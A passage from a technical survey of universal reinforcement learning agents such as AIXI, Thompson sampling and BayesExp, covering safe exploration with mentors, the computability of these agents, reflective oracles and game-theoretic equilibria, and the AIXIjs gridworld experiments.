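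The designers do not have to describe the accident or even think of it, as long as a program with limited time and memory could detect it and the class contains the corresponding μ_E. But the same caution applies to welcome events that have never happened before.

The agent can still improve on its mentor using familiar actions. If heads earns 1, tails earns 1/2 and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. However, the agent is intractable for all but very simple classes, and its performance guarantee is only asymptotic.

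*Golden Handcuffs* describes a pessimistic variant of AIXI that never starts exploring on its own. It hands control to a mentor at random times and whenever it loses confidence that it can earn rewards near the top of the range. If its mentors are safe, it avoids the actions they would avoid.

Without a mentor, a pessimistic agent can stop exploring too early, as the Bayes-optimal agent can. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) examines agents that always plan for a fixed low quantile of the outcomes they consider possible. Such an agent can settle on an inferior action that yields no new information. Its posterior then stays the same, so it repeats the action at every step and its regret grows linearly.

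### Regret bounds with an adviser

Regret bounds are a stronger guarantee because they also count the reward lost by falling into a trap. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a regret bound for an agent that can delegate actions to an adviser. The adviser must be *ε-sane*, meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it has a probability above ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

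Each of the agent's N hypotheses describes a Markov decision process and the adviser's behaviour. The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling and discards hypotheses that become too improbable. It takes an action itself only if the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis, which makes the action safe as long as the true hypothesis is among them. Otherwise, it delegates to the adviser.

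Kosoy measures regret in discounted reward as γ approaches 1. Unnormalised regret is at most of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4), and the number of delegations is at most of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 therefore divides the bound on normalised regret by about 3.2 and multiplies the bound on delegations by the same factor.

The agent can far outperform its adviser. In a bandit every action is safe, so even an adviser who acts at random is sane, but an agent that always delegated to it would never improve. The result requires finitely many hypotheses, states and actions. The regret bound grows roughly as N^1.5, and the designer has to choose the agent's parameters in advance for a particular γ.

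*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* removes the restriction to finitely many states. The agent assumes that what the mentor does in one state is also nearly right in similar states. It learns to imitate the mentor, but before taking an action it asks for help if the mentor has never shown it that action in a similar enough state.

Over T steps, the agent's risk of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's by an amount that goes to zero as T grows. A catastrophe reduces total reward by at most T, so the regret grows more slowly than T. If a state consists of n numbers, both the regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and constants, this is about 32,000 for n = 1 and 530,000 for n = 10 over a million steps.

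The regret is measured against the mentor, so if the mentor is mediocre, the agent may never do better. The agent also has to judge perfectly how similar two states are, a task the paper compares to the unsolved problem of reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### Caution without a mentor

Sunehag and Hutter suggest that an agent could first rule out every action that would lead to disaster in at least one environment in its class, and then choose optimistically among the rest. Their error bounds would apply to the environments with those actions removed.

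In the button example, the agent would never press the button, even if pressing it brings a reward of 1 forever. In the heaven-and-hell problem, it would rule out both actions and have to reconsider them. The method is useless for the class of all computable environments, because every action leads to ruin in some of them.

More recent work makes similar restrictions workable by assuming more about the environment. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) presents an agent that enters only states it has established as safe using confidence bounds. It stops exploring after a limited number of steps, and its policy is then nearly as good as the best one that stays within the safe states. The agent cannot follow a better policy if that policy passes through a state it has not established as safe.

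Another option is to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that sees an input at each step and either abstains or follows a given policy that can incur arbitrarily large losses. An agent that always begins by exploring can have infinite expected regret. A more cautious agent achieves sublinear regret if the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, although the bound worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions. But sublinear regret is impossible if every input is far from anything familiar, because the agent has no safe place to start.

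## Computing these agents and testing them

An agent that considers all computable environments must weigh infinitely many hypotheses, so no computer can run it exactly. But a computer can approximate some of these agents, in a sense that computability theory makes precise.

A number is *computable* if a program can calculate it to any requested accuracy. It is *limit computable* if a program can produce estimates that converge to it, even if nobody can tell how close the current estimate is. For example, to estimate whether a given program ever halts, one can run it and answer "no" until it halts, then "yes". The answer changes at most once and is eventually right, but while it is "no", it might still change. Leike argues that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable, because an ordinary computer cannot even approach anything harder.

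### The obstacle for each agent

A program can approximate from below the probability that AIXI's mixture gives to a history, by running all the environments in parallel and adding their contributions as they arrive. The posterior is a ratio of two such probabilities, so its estimates can rise and fall, but they still converge, which makes it limit computable. The expected value of each action is therefore limit computable too.

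Possible ties between actions are an obstacle to computing AIXI's optimal policy. Suppose two actions both have a value of exactly 0.5, and after k rounds of computation the estimates are 0.5 + 1/k for one and 0.5 − 1/k for the other, with the order reversed in every round. Both estimates converge to 0.5, but the action with the higher estimate keeps changing, so a program that picks that action never settles on one, even though either would be optimal.

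An agent can avoid this by accepting small errors. It could, for example, keep its current choice until another action's estimate is more than 0.01 higher. Once the estimates have nearly converged, the choice soon stops changing, and its value is within 0.01 of the best. Leike proves that approximate versions of AIXI are limit computable. The permitted error can shrink over time, so the loss from it vanishes.

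Exact AIXI may be harder to compute. Leike's upper bound for it is one level higher, which a computer could approach only with a *halting oracle*, a device that answers whether any given program halts. He also proves that no program can compute AIXI. If one could, some environment μ could simulate AIXI and give a reward of 0 as long as the agent acted as AIXI would, and 1 forever after any departure. AIXI would learn that its own policy earns 0 in μ, but it would always expect at least μ's prior weight from departing. It would therefore eventually depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

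The problem of ties arises twice in BayesExp, because the agent also has to choose the plan with the highest information gain. The gain is limit computable for plans of a fixed length. Leike expects that exact BayesExp is not limit computable, but he constructs a version that is. At step t, this version uses a reward-seeking policy within 2⁻ᵗ of the best and an information-seeking policy within εₜ/2 of the best, where εₜ is the threshold for starting a burst. It is still weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments if the thresholds are computable and fall slowly enough.

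A Thompson sampler has an easier planning problem because it plans in one environment at a time. If that environment is computable, a program can find an action and verify that it is nearly optimal. The obstacle is drawing the environment from the posterior. No program can list all the computable environments and nothing else, because it would have to determine which programs always produce a next observation. If the agent draws a program that runs forever without output, it cannot plan.

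Leike's thesis allows prior weights of 2^(−K), which add up to less than 1 and so can cause the same failure. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* proves its result on computing Thompson sampling only for priors whose weights add up to 1. Dividing the weights by their sum does not fix this, because a program that can approximate the original weights from below generally cannot do the same for the normalised ones.

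### Opponents as complex as the agent

A Bayesian agent usually has to be more complex than the environments in the class it considers possible. If two AIXI agents play against each other, each faces an opponent that is not computable and so is outside its class. The guarantees all assume that the true environment is in the class, so none of them applies. A larger class doesn't obviously help, because an agent that plans over that class may also be too complex to belong to it.

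Game theorists call this the *grain of truth problem*. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best strategies for players who believe that their opponents' strategies come from that class. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein solved it in 2016 with reflective oracles, which Taylor and Fallenstein had developed from ideas by Paul Christiano.

A *reflective oracle* answers questions about whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if the program itself queries the oracle. It must answer "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below p, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. For example, a program could ask whether it will itself output 1 with probability above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". A definite answer would be wrong either way. But if the oracle answers "yes"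 half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed.

The oracle also handles programs that may not halt. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle assigns the output 1 a probability between 0.3 and 0.5. Every program then defines a complete environment, so a Thompson sampler can draw from a list of all programs.

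Ties between actions also stop being an obstacle. Suppose actions A and B have values of 0.7 and 0.5. The agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.6 and asks the oracle whether this probability is more than 1/2. The oracle answers "yes", so the agent takes A. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, but then either action is optimal.

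With the oracle, a program can therefore carry out the Bayes-optimal policy for this class, and an environment that contains such an agent belongs to the class. Other programs can use the oracle to find the probabilities of the agent's actions, but not which action it will take.

Leike shows that some reflective oracle is limit computable. His algorithm starts with a finite list of questions about programs and looks for answer probabilities consistent with what those programs do in a limited number of steps. It then adds a question, allows more steps and refines the probabilities. If no consistent refinement exists, it goes back and changes earlier answers. There are finitely many possibilities at each stage, so each answer converges. Agents that use this oracle, including Thompson samplers with a suitable prior, are then limit computable too.

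### From optimality in mean to equilibrium

If the players know the game, they don't need extra exploration to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players of a repeated game come to play almost as in an ε-Nash equilibrium if they see each other's moves and their beliefs give some weight to their opponents' actual strategies. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* uses reflective oracles to construct beliefs that meet the condition on beliefs and cover all computable strategies.

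Bayesian agents can fail if they don't know the game they are playing. Leike's example is *matching pennies*, in which two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins 1 if the sides match, and the second wins 1 if they differ. Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always shows heads. They earn 2/3 and 1/3 on average, although either could win every round by adapting to the other. But if their priors are dogmatic, both players can expect permanent ruin from any change of strategy, and so never change. A player who knew the rules would not expect this penalty.

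Thompson samplers avoid this trap because they explore. To each player, the game and the other players together form an ordinary environment, which belongs to the class. If the player is asymptotically optimal in mean, the probability that it could gain more than ε by changing its policy goes to zero. When this holds for every player, play converges to an ε-Nash equilibrium. The players don't need to know the rules of the game or that other players exist.

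In matching pennies, each Thompson sampler's value approaches 1/2. Each player can guarantee 1/2 by tossing its coin, and the two values add up to 1, so neither player's value can stay well above 1/2 while the other plays a near-best response. Both players therefore end up choosing almost at random.

The proof uses the theorem that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean, and that theorem has a gap at some steps between draws. If all players have the same discount function and the same sequence εₜ, they draw environments at the same steps, and the gap doesn't affect the result at those steps. BayesExp isn't optimal in mean over all computable environments, but its weak optimality would give a similar result. If the players' policies belong to the class, the share of steps at which any of them could gain more than ε goes to zero.

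Players can converge to an equilibrium and still do badly. Leike considers a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players earn 3/4 each if both cooperate and 1/4 each if both defect. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns 1 and the cooperator earns 0. Permanent defection is an equilibrium, so two Thompson samplers may end up there. Which equilibrium they reach depends on their priors and on chance.

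Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that such convergence is impossible if a small random amount is added to each player's rewards. In matching pennies, rational players randomise only if both actions have exactly the same value, and the random change makes this almost impossible. Leike replies that his class is countable and so doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal.

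A more serious limitation is that all players must use the same reflective oracle. Many such oracles exist, and they complete the same programs differently. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* concedes this assumption is hard to justify for people or machines in general, but suggests it may be more reasonable for members of one culture or parts of a single mind.

Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles for agents that also predict their own actions. Such an agent has beliefs about whole *universes*, including itself, and treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a single prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it expects a payoff of 3/4 from cooperating and 1/4 from defecting, so it cooperates. Under standard game theory, it should defect, because its choice does not cause the copy's choice. A simplicity prior supports the agent's reasoning, since a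 universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

### The AIXIjs gridworlds

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, tested several universal agents in a JavaScript program that runs in the browser. The standard test is a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. One tile has a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step. Walking carries a penalty of 1 per step, so the best policy is to go to the dispenser and stay there. Each run lasts 200 steps, and the results are averaged over 50 runs in the same maze. Discounting is geometric with γ = 0.99.

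The agents use one of two models. In the *known-maze* model, the agent knows the layout and is uncertain only about the dispenser's location, so the model contains at most 100 environments, all equally likely at first. In the *unknown-maze* model, the agent has separate beliefs about each tile, which may be empty, a wall, a trap or a dispenser. Thompson sampling can't use this model because it contains no list of weighted environments to draw from.

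An agent chooses each action using *Monte Carlo tree search*. It typically simulates 600 possible futures of six steps each, with more of them devoted to actions that look promising, and takes the action with the best average result. The Bayes-optimal agent also simulates how its beliefs would change, so its computation grows with the number of environments it considers. A Thompson sampler plans in only one environment, so with 100 environments its planning takes roughly a hundredth as much computation.

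Aslanides measured the percentage of reachable tiles that each knowledge-seeking agent had visited after 200 steps. One agent seeks information gain, and the other two, called Square and Shannon, seek observations to which they assign low probability. The table shows the average and standard deviation over the 50 runs.

| Agent | Known maze | Unknown maze |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
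| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

In the known maze, the agents only have to learn where the dispenser is. Once the information-seeking agent finds it, it has nothing left to learn and wanders at random. Square and Shannon stay at the dispenser because its payouts are the only unpredictable thing left. In the unknown maze, the agents can still learn something from every unvisited tile. When Aslanides put a source of random observations next to the starting point, Square and Shannon watched it indefinitely, and the information-seeking agent ignored it.

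In the known maze, Square and Shannon also collected more reward than the Bayes-optimal agent, although reward is not their goal. Aslanides had no good explanation. The result doesn't contradict the theory, because Bayes-optimality is about expected reward averaged over the agent's prior and assumes perfect planning, whereas the test used one fixed maze and an approximate planner.

The Bayes-optimal agent did worse with the unknown-maze model than with the known-maze model. In the unknown-maze model, finding one dispenser does not rule out others, so the agent kept exploring after it had found the only one.

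### Why Thompson sampling started slowly

The Thompson sampler took much longer than the Bayes-optimal agent to start earning reward. It did not find the dispenser before step 50 in any of its 50 runs. Aslanides attributes this slow start to the sampler's tendency to commit to irrelevant or inferior policies. The sampler still did better than Q-learning with occasional random actions.

The short planning horizon makes this worse. Each environment the agent draws has its dispenser on one tile. On an empty 10 × 10 grid, only 27 of the other 99 tiles are within six steps of a corner, and walls make many routes longer. An agent that starts in the corner will therefore usually draw an environment whose dispenser is too far away for its planner to reach. None of its simulated futures then contains a reward, so it has no reason to walk toward the dispenser. The Bayes-optimal agent gives every unvisited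 tile some chance of holding the dispenser, so it has a reason to explore nearby tiles from the first step.

The result is therefore weak evidence about the algorithm in the theorem, which follows an optimal policy for a whole effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, the first six steps carry only 6% of the discount weight, and it takes 459 steps to cover 99%, more than twice the length of a run. A sampler with a perfect planner would walk straight to the tile it had drawn. It could still waste time there, but it would test one location per draw.

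### What small tests leave open

*AIXIJS* includes BayesExp but reports no comparison with it. In the known maze, BayesExp would probably behave much like the Bayes-optimal agent. The only thing to learn is where the reward dispenser is, so looking for information is nearly the same as looking for reward, and nothing is left to explore once the agent has found the dispenser. Exploration is added to a Bayes-optimal agent so that it will try options that its prior wrongly makes unattractive, and this maze has no such options.

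A richer class would be a better test, but it quickly becomes too large to compute with. Even a 6 × 6 grid in which every tile is either empty or a wall allows 2³⁶ possible mazes, about 69 billion. Poor planning can also hide differences between agents. Aslanides found that with very few simulated futures, even an agent that knew the true environment failed to find the dispenser.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2017 survey by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, also compares such agents in gridworlds. These experiments can show how an approximation behaves in its first few hundred steps and expose practical problems, such as those caused by long commitments. They can't confirm or refute theorems about behavior in the limit, because an asymptotically optimal agent may perform badly for any finite number of steps.

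Cohen and colleagues used gridworlds to compare Inq with other agents that have asymptotic guarantees. Inq's expected information gain is tractable in such small environment classes, but with a planning horizon of only six steps, as in *AIXIJS*, Inq could not plan exploratory expeditions of seven steps or more. These can make up to 1/7 of its exploration probability, and the proof that Inq is strongly optimal relies on expeditions of every length.

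In their paper on curiosity, Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested Mentee, the agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, in a simple non-ergodic environment. Mentee outperformed both its weak mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. A short test can reveal more in such an environment than in an ordinary maze, because a permanent mistake can reduce an agent's reward for the rest of the run.
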